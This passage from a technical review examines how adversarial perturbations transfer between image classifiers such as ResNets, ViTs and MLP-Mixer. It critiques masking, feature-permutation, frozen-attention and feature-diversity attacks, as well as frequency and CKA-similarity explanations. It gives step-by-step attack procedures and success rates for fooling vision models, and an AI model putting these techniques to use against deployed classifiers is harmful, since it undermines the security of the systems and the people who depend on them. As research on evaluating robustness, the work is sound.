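The headline improvement of "up to 38.0%" on ResMLP is in percentage points. It comes from a different source model, Mixer-L/16, with random resizing and padding as the base attack, where masking raised the success rate on ResMLP-36 more than sixfold, from 6.9% to 44.9%. That is the best case. The median gain on ResMLP-36 was 24.4 points across the twelve combinations of three Mixer sources and four base attacks that Lyu and colleagues tested. In the journal version, *Maxwell's Demon in MLP-Mixer*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024)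 claim an improvement of up to 55.9%, without specifying in the abstract whether that means points or percent.

Lyu and colleagues argue that the gains against other MLP models arise because the mask breaks the token-mixing and channel-mixing that the source relies on. They attribute the gains against convolutional networks and transformers to an effect like that of dropout, a training method that switches off random units to prevent overfitting.

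The gains do not follow that division. With plain PGD, masking added more points against VGG-16 (22.3) and MobileNet-v2 (24.0) than against either MLP model (15.2 and 8.0). With momentum, it added the most points against ResMLP-36, but the rates on all seven normally trained targets rose by factors of 1.9 to 3.1, and the largest relative increase was on DeiT-B, a transformer. A general regularizing effect would explain this pattern without any special role for Mixer's operator.

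The mask also can't isolate the effect of token mixing. It removes entries from the input to the whole layer, so the token-mixing MLP, the channel-mixing MLP and the skip connection around them all lose the same information. Lyu and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two MLPs. An attacker could mask only the token-mixing MLP's input in one run and only the channel-mixing MLP's input in another. If the first run accounted for most of the gain, there would be some reason to attribute the gain to token mixing.

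In Lyu and colleagues' tests, plain PGD from Mixer-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 2.6% of images, while Benz and colleagues' figures, corrected for clean errors, give about 27% for the same pair and budget. Lyu and colleagues used 50 steps instead of seven, which probably made the perturbations more specific to Mixer, and they tested on images that 30 models all classify correctly, which are probably easy ones. The gains over plain PGD might be smaller if that baseline were stronger.

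### Mixer against a convolutional source

Lyu and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from attacks on ViTs. Self-Ensemble sends the output of every layer through the network's final classifier and averages the results, treating the network as many networks of different depths. Token Refinement trains a separate classifier for each layer and averages the losses. Neither helped much on Mixer alone. Lyu and colleagues report that, with the mask added, perturbations from Mixer-B/16 fooled VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and the adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 more often than those from the convolutional DenseNet-201.

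In this comparison, a source without convolution beat a convolutional source on convolutional targets, which seems to be evidence against a strong form of the operator hypothesis. But the Mixer was heavily modified, while the DenseNet-201 perturbations apparently came from the ordinary base attacks on an unmodified model. DenseNet-201 might regain its lead if an attacker applied similar random masking to it.

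A third source in the study, Mixer-Glu, is a Mixer whose MLPs include gates, in which one set of features multiplies another. Without masking, its perturbations fooled ResMLP-36 on 73.0% of images under random resizing, compared with 26.1% for Mixer-B/16 and 57.8% for Mixer-B/16 with masks. Mixer-Glu and Mixer-B/16 both mix tokens with fully connected layers, yet their unmasked rates differed more in this test than the masked and unmasked rates of Mixer-B/16. Masking added little to Mixer-Glu's rates on convolutional targets, only 0.5 points on VGG-16 with momentum. The gates may explain Mixer-Glu's higher transfer, but Lyu and colleagues do not describe how it was trained, and a change of training recipe alone can produce gaps of this size.

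According to *Maxwell's Demon in MLP-Mixer*, the journal version added defended networks as targets, including two ResNet-50s trained with fast forms of adversarial training and a ResNet-152 that filters noise from its features. No new attack designed for an MLP source model appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

### Rearranging positions inside ResNet-50

Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, argue that perturbations from convolutional networks transfer badly to ViTs and MLP models because the perturbations contain no long-range structure. To give a convolutional source the long-range mixing it lacks, their Feature Permutation Attack rearranges values within ResNet-50's feature maps during the attack.

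The attack inserts an extra step before one of the convolutions:

1. Take the first share $\gamma$ of the channels in the feature map.
2. For each of these channels, decide at random, with probability $p$, whether to rearrange it.
3. In the chosen channels, move the values to new positions, and leave all other channels as they are.
4. Continue through the network, compute the gradient back through the rearrangement, and take an ordinary I-FGSM step.

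FPA-R randomly shuffles a channel's values over the whole grid, while FPA-N swaps each value with one of its four neighbours. Neither needs extra parameters or arithmetic. For 5,000 images, FPA-N took 4.3 minutes, compared with 4.2 for plain I-FGSM.

Wu and Luo used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 steps of 2/255. They attacked ImageNet images that were classified correctly before the attack and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows transfer rates from ResNet-50 to eight of their fourteen targets. Random resizing changes the image but not the network.

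| Target | I-FGSM | Random resizing | Random shuffle | Neighbour swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 43.3 | 67.9 | 56.8 | 70.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.4 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 75.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.5 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 42.9 |
| ViT-B | 4.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 | 25.4 |
| Swin-B | 5.0 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 25.8 |
| Mixer-B | 8.8 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 30.2 |
| ResMLP | 7.9 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 31.4 |
| gMLP | 7.1 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 30.8 |

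In the I-FGSM column, which shows plain transfer, perturbations from ResNet-50 fooled the three MLP targets on 7% to 9% of images and the four transformers on 4% to 5%. Benz and colleagues likewise found that transferred perturbations fooled Mixer-B more often than ViT-B.

Neighbour swaps gave the highest rate on all fourteen targets. Wu and Luo claim that the random shuffle outperforms every earlier attack on average, but their reported averages do not match their individual rates. Recalculating from those rates gives an average of 44.1% instead of 45.6% for the neighbour swap, and 33.7% instead of 37.7% for the random shuffle. The shuffle therefore has about the same average as random resizing (34.1%) and linear backpropagation (34.0%).

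### Does the gain come from long-range mixing?

The neighbour swap beat the random shuffle by 9 to 12 points on every transformer and MLP target, which is evidence against long-range connections being the cause. If they were, the shuffle should have done better, because it moves a value about half the image's width on average and can carry it from one corner to the opposite one. Wu and Luo place the neighbour swap after ResNet-50's second block, on a 56×56 grid whose positions lie four pixels apart. The swap therefore moves a value by about four pixels, a distance the next 3×3 convolution already covers.

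The two versions also differ in other settings. The swap affects 30% of channels on average and the shuffle only 6%, and the shuffle comes later, after the fifth block. This is probably the fifth of ResNet-50's sixteen blocks, because a shuffle after the last stage would change nothing, as the network then averages all the positions. Wu and Luo varied the share of channels, the probability and the layer, and report that the neighbour swap did better throughout. They think it did better because it preserves the local arrangement of features, which fits poorly with their claim that the attack works because of long-range mixing. Their ablation averages results over all fourteen targets, half of them convolutional, so it does not show whether the best settings differ for transformers and MLP models.

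Imitating global mixing should help less against Swin-B, which uses windowed attention, than against ViT-B. The neighbour swap raised the rate by about the same amount on both, 20.8 points on Swin-B and 21.0 on ViT-B.

Wu and Luo give a second explanation, that the permutation changes the source at every step and so acts like an ensemble of networks. Other attacks show that random changes inside the source can raise transfer without imitating another operator. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) adds random noise to intermediate features, where the only added computation is generating the noise, and reports better transfer on ImageNet for both convolutional networks and transformers. *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) describes an earlier method, Ghost networks, which applies dropout and random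 scaling throughout the source. The paper argues that varying the features of later layers works better than varying those of early layers. The masking attack on Mixer belongs with these methods, since Mixer already connects all patches and random disturbance still improves transfer from it.

Regularization alone does not easily explain one of Wu and Luo's results. The random shuffle is weaker than random resizing against the seven convolutional targets (a mean of 50.1% versus 55.4%) but stronger against the four transformers (16.1% versus 11.0%) and the three MLP models (19.0% versus 15.3%). If both attacks only prevented overfitting to ResNet-50, the better one should be better against every family. Rearranging features seems to shift the perturbation towards patterns that transformers and MLP models respond to, and the neighbour swap does so more strongly than the random shuffle.

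The combined attacks support the same conclusion. Against Mixer-B, random resizing adds 6.9 points to plain I-FGSM and 6.0 points to the neighbour swap, so the gains from resizing and swapping are nearly additive. Against VGG-19, resizing adds 24.6 points to plain I-FGSM but only 9.8 to the neighbour swap. This would be expected if both methods address the same problem, but the rate on VGG-19 is also closer to its ceiling, which could limit the gain.

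The attack probably has an effect specific to these targets, but the evidence does not support long-range mixing as the reason. Swapping neighbours may instead penalize perturbations that depend on the exact arrangement of nearby features, and convolutional networks may rely on that arrangement more than other networks do.

Two experiments could test the long-range explanation. One is to draw a single random permutation and keep it for all 50 steps, which would preserve the long-range connections but remove most of the ensemble effect. The other is to apply the neighbour swap to a source that already mixes globally, such as ViT-B or Mixer-B, where it should add little if it works by supplying missing long-range connections. Wu and Luo describe their method as independent of architecture but report results only for ResNet-50.

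### Freezing the attention weights

Attacks on transformer sources can change how the operator behaves in the gradient. The output of a self-attention layer is $AV$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values. A small change in the image alters the output in two ways:

$$d(AV) = A\,dV + (dA)\,V$$

The attack PNA drops the second term by treating the attention weights as constants during backpropagation. The resulting gradient is that of a network that mixes patches with a fixed linear map. ResMLP's single token-mixing layer is also a fixed linear map, but it is the same for every image, whereas the frozen attention weights differ between images. If the token-mixing operator determines transfer, PNA should help most against ResMLP.

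*Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses PNA as a baseline for its own attack. The tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 images, one per class, that nearly all the models classified correctly. The paper's own attack ran for 30 steps. The table shows the percentage of images whose predicted label changed, for two transformer sources: CaiT-S, a design for deeper transformers, and ConViT-B.

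| Source and attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Mixer-B/16 | ResMLP-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S, momentum | 34.8 | 20.1 | 28.2 | 43.3 |
| CaiT-S, PNA | 39.4 | 30.5 | 46.9 | 70.8 |
| CaiT-S, momentum and feature diversity | 46.4 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| ConViT-B, momentum | 32.9 | 18.2 | 29.1 | 42.5 |
| ConViT-B, momentum and feature diversity | 49.1 | 44.7 | 65.5 | 80.3 |

Compared with momentum alone, PNA from CaiT-S gained 27.5 points on ResMLP-24 and 18.7 on Mixer-B/16, but only 4.6 on ResNet-50 and 10.4 on ResNet-101. The operator hypothesis predicts this order. Unlike masks or shuffles, PNA makes no random changes that could act as a regularizer.

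The result has weaknesses as a test. Gao and colleagues do not say whether their PNA run included momentum or PatchOut, the companion step published with PNA, so the gains may reflect more than frozen attention. PNA also raised the rate on a distilled DeiT-B from 23.4% to 49.4%, nearly as large a gain as on ResMLP-24, although DeiT-B uses ordinary attention. On ViT-L/16, the gain was one point. Such a large difference between two transformer targets suggests that much of the variation comes from something other than the operator, perhaps training.

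### Making the source's tokens alike

Gao and colleagues' attack acts on the output of the mixing operator and leaves the operator itself unchanged. Repeated averaging by self-attention makes the tokens of an image increasingly similar as they pass through the layers, which is known as feature collapse. Skip connections and feed-forward layers (pairs of fully connected layers that process each token separately) counteract it. The attack searches for a perturbation that speeds up the collapse.

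It measures the diversity of a layer's features by how far the tokens lie from their mean. For a table $z$ with $n$ tokens as rows,

$$r(z) = \lVert z - \mathbf{1} z_0^T \rVert_F, \qquad z_0 = \frac{1}{n} z^T \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If all tokens are identical, $r(z) = 0$. The mean enters because it is the single vector closest to all the tokens, which one finds by setting the derivative of the squared distance, $2nz_0 - 2z^T\mathbf{1}$, to zero. The attack then raises

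$$J = -\sum_{k} \big[\log r(z_k)\big]^{\beta}$$

over a set of middle layers $k$, and raising $J$ lowers the diversity. The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly. Gao and colleagues measure $z_k$ after attention and before the feed-forward layers. They use layers 5 to 9 in most of their transformers, because features in earlier layers contain too little information about the class and those near the end are too specific to the model. The loss does not involve the image's label at all.

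Adding the feature-diversity loss to the momentum attack raised the success rate of adversarial examples crafted on ConViT-B by 36.4 percentage points on Mixer-B/16 and 37.8 on ResMLP-24, compared with 16.2 on ResNet-50. Gao and colleagues attribute the high rates on MLP models to the feed-forward layers these models share with ViTs. These are the channel-mixing MLPs in Mixer.

Shared feed-forward layers cannot be the whole explanation. Mixer-B/16 has them whichever loss the attacker uses, yet with momentum alone, perturbations from ConViT-B and CaiT-S fooled Mixer-B/16 slightly less often than ResNet-50. Perturbations fool MLP models clearly more often than ResNet-50 only once the attack changes, so the difference depends on the objective as well as on the networks. Both MLP targets also share 16-pixel patches, a single resolution and global mixing with a standard ViT, and any of these could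 help a perturbation that makes tokens alike. The changed attack raised the fooling rate on ResNet-101 by 26.5 points, a larger relative increase than on Mixer-B/16.

ConvNeXt would be a better target for testing this explanation. Its pointwise layers work much like a transformer's feed-forward layers, but it mixes positions by convolution. If shared feed-forward layers were enough for transfer, the feature-diversity attack should fool ConvNeXt about as often as it fools Mixer. Gao and colleagues did not test ConvNeXt.

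ConViT, which has no convolutional blocks, is the only hybrid used as a source in these experiments, and no 2026 study appears to have filled the gap. Visformer would be a good source for such a study. An attacker could swap neighbouring features in its convolutional first stage in one run and freeze the attention weights of its later stages in another, then compare the gains on ResNet-50, ViT-B and Mixer-B. Both runs would use the same weights and the same stem, so any difference in which targets benefit would come from the part of the network that the attacker altered.

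## Explanations from image frequency and feature similarity

If two networks respond to the same things in an image, a perturbation that fools one should plausibly fool the other. Several groups have tried to explain transfer this way without altering or retraining the networks, mainly by measuring which image frequencies a network relies on and how closely its internal features resemble another network's.

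### Filtering the test images

An image is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves, which complete only a few cycles across the picture, carry its broad shapes and shading, while fast waves carry edges, texture and noise. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels completes 14 cycles. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ gives the strength and position of every wave. A low-pass filter sets the fast waves to zero and turns the rest back into a picture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write it as

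$$x^{low} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_B \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big), \qquad M_B(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sqrt{u^2+v^2} < B/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ and $v$ count cycles across the width and height, and $B$ is the bandwidth. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who designed Visformer.) A small $B$ leaves a blurred image. A high-pass filter removes the slow waves instead, which leaves mostly outlines and texture.

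Benz and colleagues filtered the clean images of their 2017 competition set and plotted each network's accuracy against the bandwidth. Under low-pass filtering the ResNets lost accuracy fastest. The ResNet-50 pre-trained on hashtagged photographs beat ViT-L/16 at large bandwidths and fell behind it at small ones. Under high-pass filtering the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. Benz and colleagues concluded that ViTs rely more on low frequencies and convolutional networks more on high ones. (One sentence in their analysis has convolutional networks leaning on low frequencies, but this looks like a slip, since their conclusion says high.)

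The Mixers' accuracy fell more sharply than the ViTs' at low-pass bandwidths from 60 to 180. Benz and colleagues judged that in both tests, apart from the level of accuracy, the Mixers' trend was closer to that of convolutional networks.

This is hard to reconcile with the transfer results. Hwang and colleagues found that ResMLP and gMLP, two MLP models with 16-pixel patches, cluster with DeiT and ViT. Neither is Mixer, which could explain the discrepancy, but it also appears within Benz and colleagues' data. There, Mixer-B shares more adversarial examples with ViT-B than with ResNet-50, although Mixer's accuracy curve resembles a ResNet's. Filtering clean images shows which information a network needs to recognize a class, and an attacker may exploit something else.

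### Filtering the perturbation

Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbation instead of the image, on networks including Mixer, ConvNeXt and two kinds of hybrid. They ran 40 steps of PGD on each network and split the perturbation into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. They added only the low or only the high frequencies to the image and measured accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for budgets of 0.003 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 and 2.6 brightness levels. T2T-ViT is a transformer whose first layers merge neighbouring tokens step by step.

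| Network | Clean | Low only, 0.003 | High only, 0.003 | High only, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 31.1 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | 84.0 | 81.4 | 29.2 | 7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 | 3.3 |

High frequencies did more damage than low ones to every network in the table, including ViT-B. But the low-pass filter kept only 32×32 of the 224×224 frequency components (about 2%), while the high-pass filter kept 192×192 (about 73%), so comparing networks within a column is more reliable than comparing the two bands.

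In the high-frequency columns, Mixer, ConvNeXt and both hybrids lie between ViT-B and the ResNet. At the larger budget they are within two points of one another, although they mix tokens with fully connected layers, convolution and attention respectively. The result for the ResNet hybrid suggests that putting convolutional layers in front of a transformer is enough to make it sensitive to high frequencies. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the edges and lines that such layers learn to detect. Mixer-B has no such layers and has the same patch stem as ViT-B, so it must be sensitive for another reason. One possible reason is that this ViT-B, unlike the Mixer, had extra pre-training on ImageNet-21K.

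Chen and colleagues took a third approach and applied the low-pass filter to the whole adversarial image. They tested four attacks on the small images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. As they let in higher frequencies, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For most of the rise, accuracy was nearly the same on adversarial and clean images. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B already lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy to the perturbation at low and middle frequencies. Swin-B behaved like the other two despite its local attention windows.

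Training changed this pattern too. In adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet models, low and middle frequencies separated adversarial images from clean ones, much as in the transformers. The token-mixing operator therefore does not determine which frequencies carry an attack.

### Does frequency content predict transfer?

Shao and colleagues use their frequency results to explain transfer, but they present the explanation as an assumption and do not measure the link. They reason that high-frequency patterns are specific to each network and that ViTs depend on them less. Perturbations computed on a ViT must then rely on more general features, which would explain why they fool convolutional networks more often than perturbations computed on convolutional networks fool ViTs.

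Other transfer results allow a rough check of this explanation. ConvNeXt and Mixer are about equally sensitive to high frequencies at the larger budget, and both are far more sensitive than ViT-B, so if the explanation is right, both should be worse sources than ViT-B. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Mixer-B was a clearly worse source than ViT-B, but ConvNeXt-B was about as good. The two studies used different sizes of ConvNeXt, though.

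Results for the hybrids are also mixed. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mahmood and colleagues, perturbations from BiT-50 fooled a ViT with a ResNet in front less often than a plain ViT, although the hybrid's greater sensitivity to high frequencies should make it more vulnerable to perturbations from convolutional networks. Perturbations from the hybrid fooled convolutional networks more often than those from ViT-B/16 did, but the reasoning of Shao and colleagues would predict the opposite.

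A network's robustness to its own perturbations is also a poor guide to how well they transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under direct AutoAttack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. It used each of these ten models as the source for nine transfer attacks on the other defended models. The correlation between a source's robustness and the success of its perturbations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a finding that ViTs are more robust does not by itself explain how well their perturbations transfer.

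Hwang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that high frequencies determine which networks share adversarial examples. When they restricted PGD to low frequencies, the similarity scores among eight networks still agreed closely with those from ordinary PGD. If high frequencies were the deciding factor, the restriction should have changed how the network pairs ranked by similarity.

The spectral studies by Benz, Shao, Chen and their colleagues describe the networks and their perturbations, but none tests whether frequency content predicts the transfer rate. A direct test would split ResNet-50's perturbation into frequency bands, as Shao and colleagues did, and try each band on ViT-B, Mixer-B and ConvNeXt. The bands would need equal strength, because a weaker perturbation transfers less at any frequency.

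### Repeated stripes and tiles

Benz and colleagues also considered the position of features as a possible explanation. Their toy task has only two training images, each a grey square of 224×224 pixels with a black stripe through the centre, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. On these images they trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a ViT, each with between 4.5 and 5 million parameters. They then attacked the networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and DDN, which both search for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean norm, that changes the prediction.

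| Network | Length found by C&W | Length found by DDN |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Fully connected | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| ViT | 27.8 | 60.0 |

The convolutional network was the easiest to fool, and its perturbations repeated the other class's stripe all over the image. The fully connected network's perturbations had mainly a single stripe in the centre, and the ViT's consisted of square patches. Benz and colleagues attribute the repetition to shift invariance, meaning that a convolutional network recognizes a pattern wherever it appears. The fully connected network was trained on images with stripes only in the centre and learned to detect them there.

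In a simple model, repeating a pattern reduces the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. Suppose the network adds up evidence from $n$ separate stripes, each of strength $s$. The evidence grows as $ns$, but the Euclidean length of the perturbation grows only as $s\sqrt{n}$. To reach a fixed amount of evidence $E$, the attacker can use $s = E/n$, which makes the length proportional to $E/\sqrt{n}$, so many faint stripes give a shorter perturbation than one strong stripe. Under a per-pixel limit the attacker gains even more, because adding stripes does not reduce the strength allowed for the first.

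Benz and colleagues concede that "this link is vague", and two training images cannot establish it. They also did not test perturbations from one toy network on the others, so the task concerns robustness, not transfer. They left out Mixer, whose token-mixing weights depend on position, as in a fully connected network, but which applies the same patch embedding and channel mixing to every patch. By this argument, Mixer should behave less like a convolutional network than a ResNet does, but its filtering curves are close to those of the ResNets.

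Universal perturbations from both ViT and Mixer show tiles, similar to the square patches of the toy ViT. ViT-L/16, which was the most robust to universal perturbations, also had the smoothest patterns. The tiles are good evidence that a patch stem leaves its grid in the perturbation, but not that the grid makes the perturbation transfer to other networks. Mixer-B's universal perturbation, whose tiles match ViT-B's patch size, fooled ViT-B only slightly more often than ResNet-50's did.

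Patch size seems to affect transfer between transformers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that transfer was extremely high between transformers with the same patch size, and that patch size mattered more than model size. These models also all use attention, so aligned patch grids may help transfer only when the rest of the network is similar.

### Similarity of internal features

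Frequency curves describe one network at a time. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, instead compared networks in pairs and asked whether similar features go with high transfer. Their main measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares a layer of one network with a layer of another:

1. Feed the same $n$ images to both networks and record the activations of each layer.
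2. For each layer, build an $n \times n$ table of how similar its responses to every pair of images are. Call the tables $K$ and $L$.
3. Measure how strongly the two tables depend on each other, with a statistic called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and scale the result:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means that images with similar features in one layer also have similar features in the other. The layers can have different widths because both tables are $n \times n$. However, *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) cites earlier work in which CKA was spuriously high even between two random networks.

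Klause and Bunzel added their own measure, Diagonal Box Similarity, which averages CKA only over layers at roughly the same relative depth, because comparing an early layer of one network with a late layer of another is not very informative. They applied both measures to 20 convolutional networks from a public library: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, MNASNet and several versions each of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and RegNet. The set contains no transformer, MLP model, hybrid or ConvNeXt.

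The CKA scores varied little, ranging from 0.32 to 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The Diagonal Box Similarity scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. Klause and Bunzel ran 14 attacks from every network and correlated similarity with transfer in four ways (Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and distance correlation). No attack showed a consistent correlation across source networks. AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets showed some relationship, but the ResNets and RegNets showed none. The strongest correlations, above 0.8, included those for PGD and FGSM from AlexNet. Klause and Bunzel discounted these because AlexNet's success rates varied by only seven points between targets. They also used absolute values, so a correlation in which similar networks shared fewer adversarial examples would have counted as support.

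A symmetric similarity score also cannot account for differences between how well attacks transfer to a model and how well they transfer from it, because a pair's similarity is the same in both directions. In these data, RegNet-X-32GF was the easiest target under all 14 attacks but the worst source under eight of them, while AlexNet was the hardest target under eight and the best source under eight.

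The transfer rates themselves may be unreliable. Ten of the 14 attacks averaged 89% or more on other networks, while attacks on their own source network averaged 87%. Some of these attacks, such as DeepFool, search for the smallest change that fools the source network, and changes this small normally transfer badly, as those from FAB-t did in tests by Iijima and colleagues.

### Correlation on known pairs and prediction of new ones

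Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict a pair of networks' success rate from their similarity score and numbers of layers. They fitted it to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table compares its squared error with that of always predicting the average. The black-box attacks here use only the source network's outputs, not its gradients.

| Attacks | Reduction in squared error | Predictions within one point |
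|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 99% | 96% |
| Black-box, untargeted | 95% | 74% |
| C&W, targeted | 98% | 91% |
| C&W, untargeted | 94% | 71% |
| PGD and FGSM, targeted | −6% | 4% |
| PGD and FGSM, untargeted | −19% | 1% |

The tree did very well on black-box and C&W attacks but worse than a constant guess on PGD and FGSM, the basic gradient attacks used in most transfer studies. Klause and Bunzel could not find the pattern behind its successes. For instance, SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, but that pair had one of the lowest transfer rates.

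The successful predictions may not depend on similarity at all. Twenty networks form 380 ordered pairs, and a random 80/20 split puts about 30 of each network's 38 pairs into the fitting data. The layer counts nearly identify each network, so a tree could learn that RegNet-X-32GF is an easy target and SqueezeNet a hard one. It could then predict transfer well for a new pair of networks that appear in other fitted pairs, without using their similarity. Refitting the tree without the similarity scores would show how much they contribute.

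A correlation across measured pairs may not hold for a new network, and security teams usually need to predict transfer to a network that nobody has measured. As with the regression by Hwang and colleagues, the way to test this is to hold out every pair that involves a chosen network or, better, a whole family. Fitting on ResNets and ViTs and then predicting transfer rates for ConvNeXt and Mixer would test whether the correlation between feature similarity and transfer holds across families, which a set of 20 convolutional networks cannot show.

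Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, tried to predict transfer without knowing the attack or the weights of either network. They took feature vectors from five convolutional networks on three image datasets and projected the source's and target's vectors into the same low-dimensional space. They measured the mismatch by the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point in one set and its nearest neighbour in the other. This distance had a correlation of −0.56 with the target's accuracy under FGSM, and a linear fit explained 32% of the variance.

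Dale and colleagues conclude from the correlation that similar features help an attack, but its negative sign contradicts this. It means that the target was more accurate under attack, and so less often fooled, when the features were similar. Accuracy under attack also depends on the difficulty of the dataset, not only on the effect of the attack. For perturbations from a ResNet tested on a MobileNet, the feature distances on the three datasets were 0.09, 0.12 and 0.22, the accuracies under attack were 89%, 79% and 74%, and the drops in accuracy caused by the attack were 10%, 11% and 7%. The smallest drop occurred where the features were least similar, which fits their claim, but three points are far too few to settle the matter.

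These measures already appear in proposals for security testing. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) recommends that an organization test its model with perturbations from at least one source of high CKA similarity and one of low similarity, with suggested limits of 0.55 and 0.35. It cites Klause and Bunzel as proof that CKA can estimate black-box success rates and adds no experiment. Choosing varied sources is sensible whatever the measure. But the limits come from the same 20 convolutional networks, whose highest score was 0.57, so an organization testing a Mixer or a hybrid has no evidence that they apply to its model.
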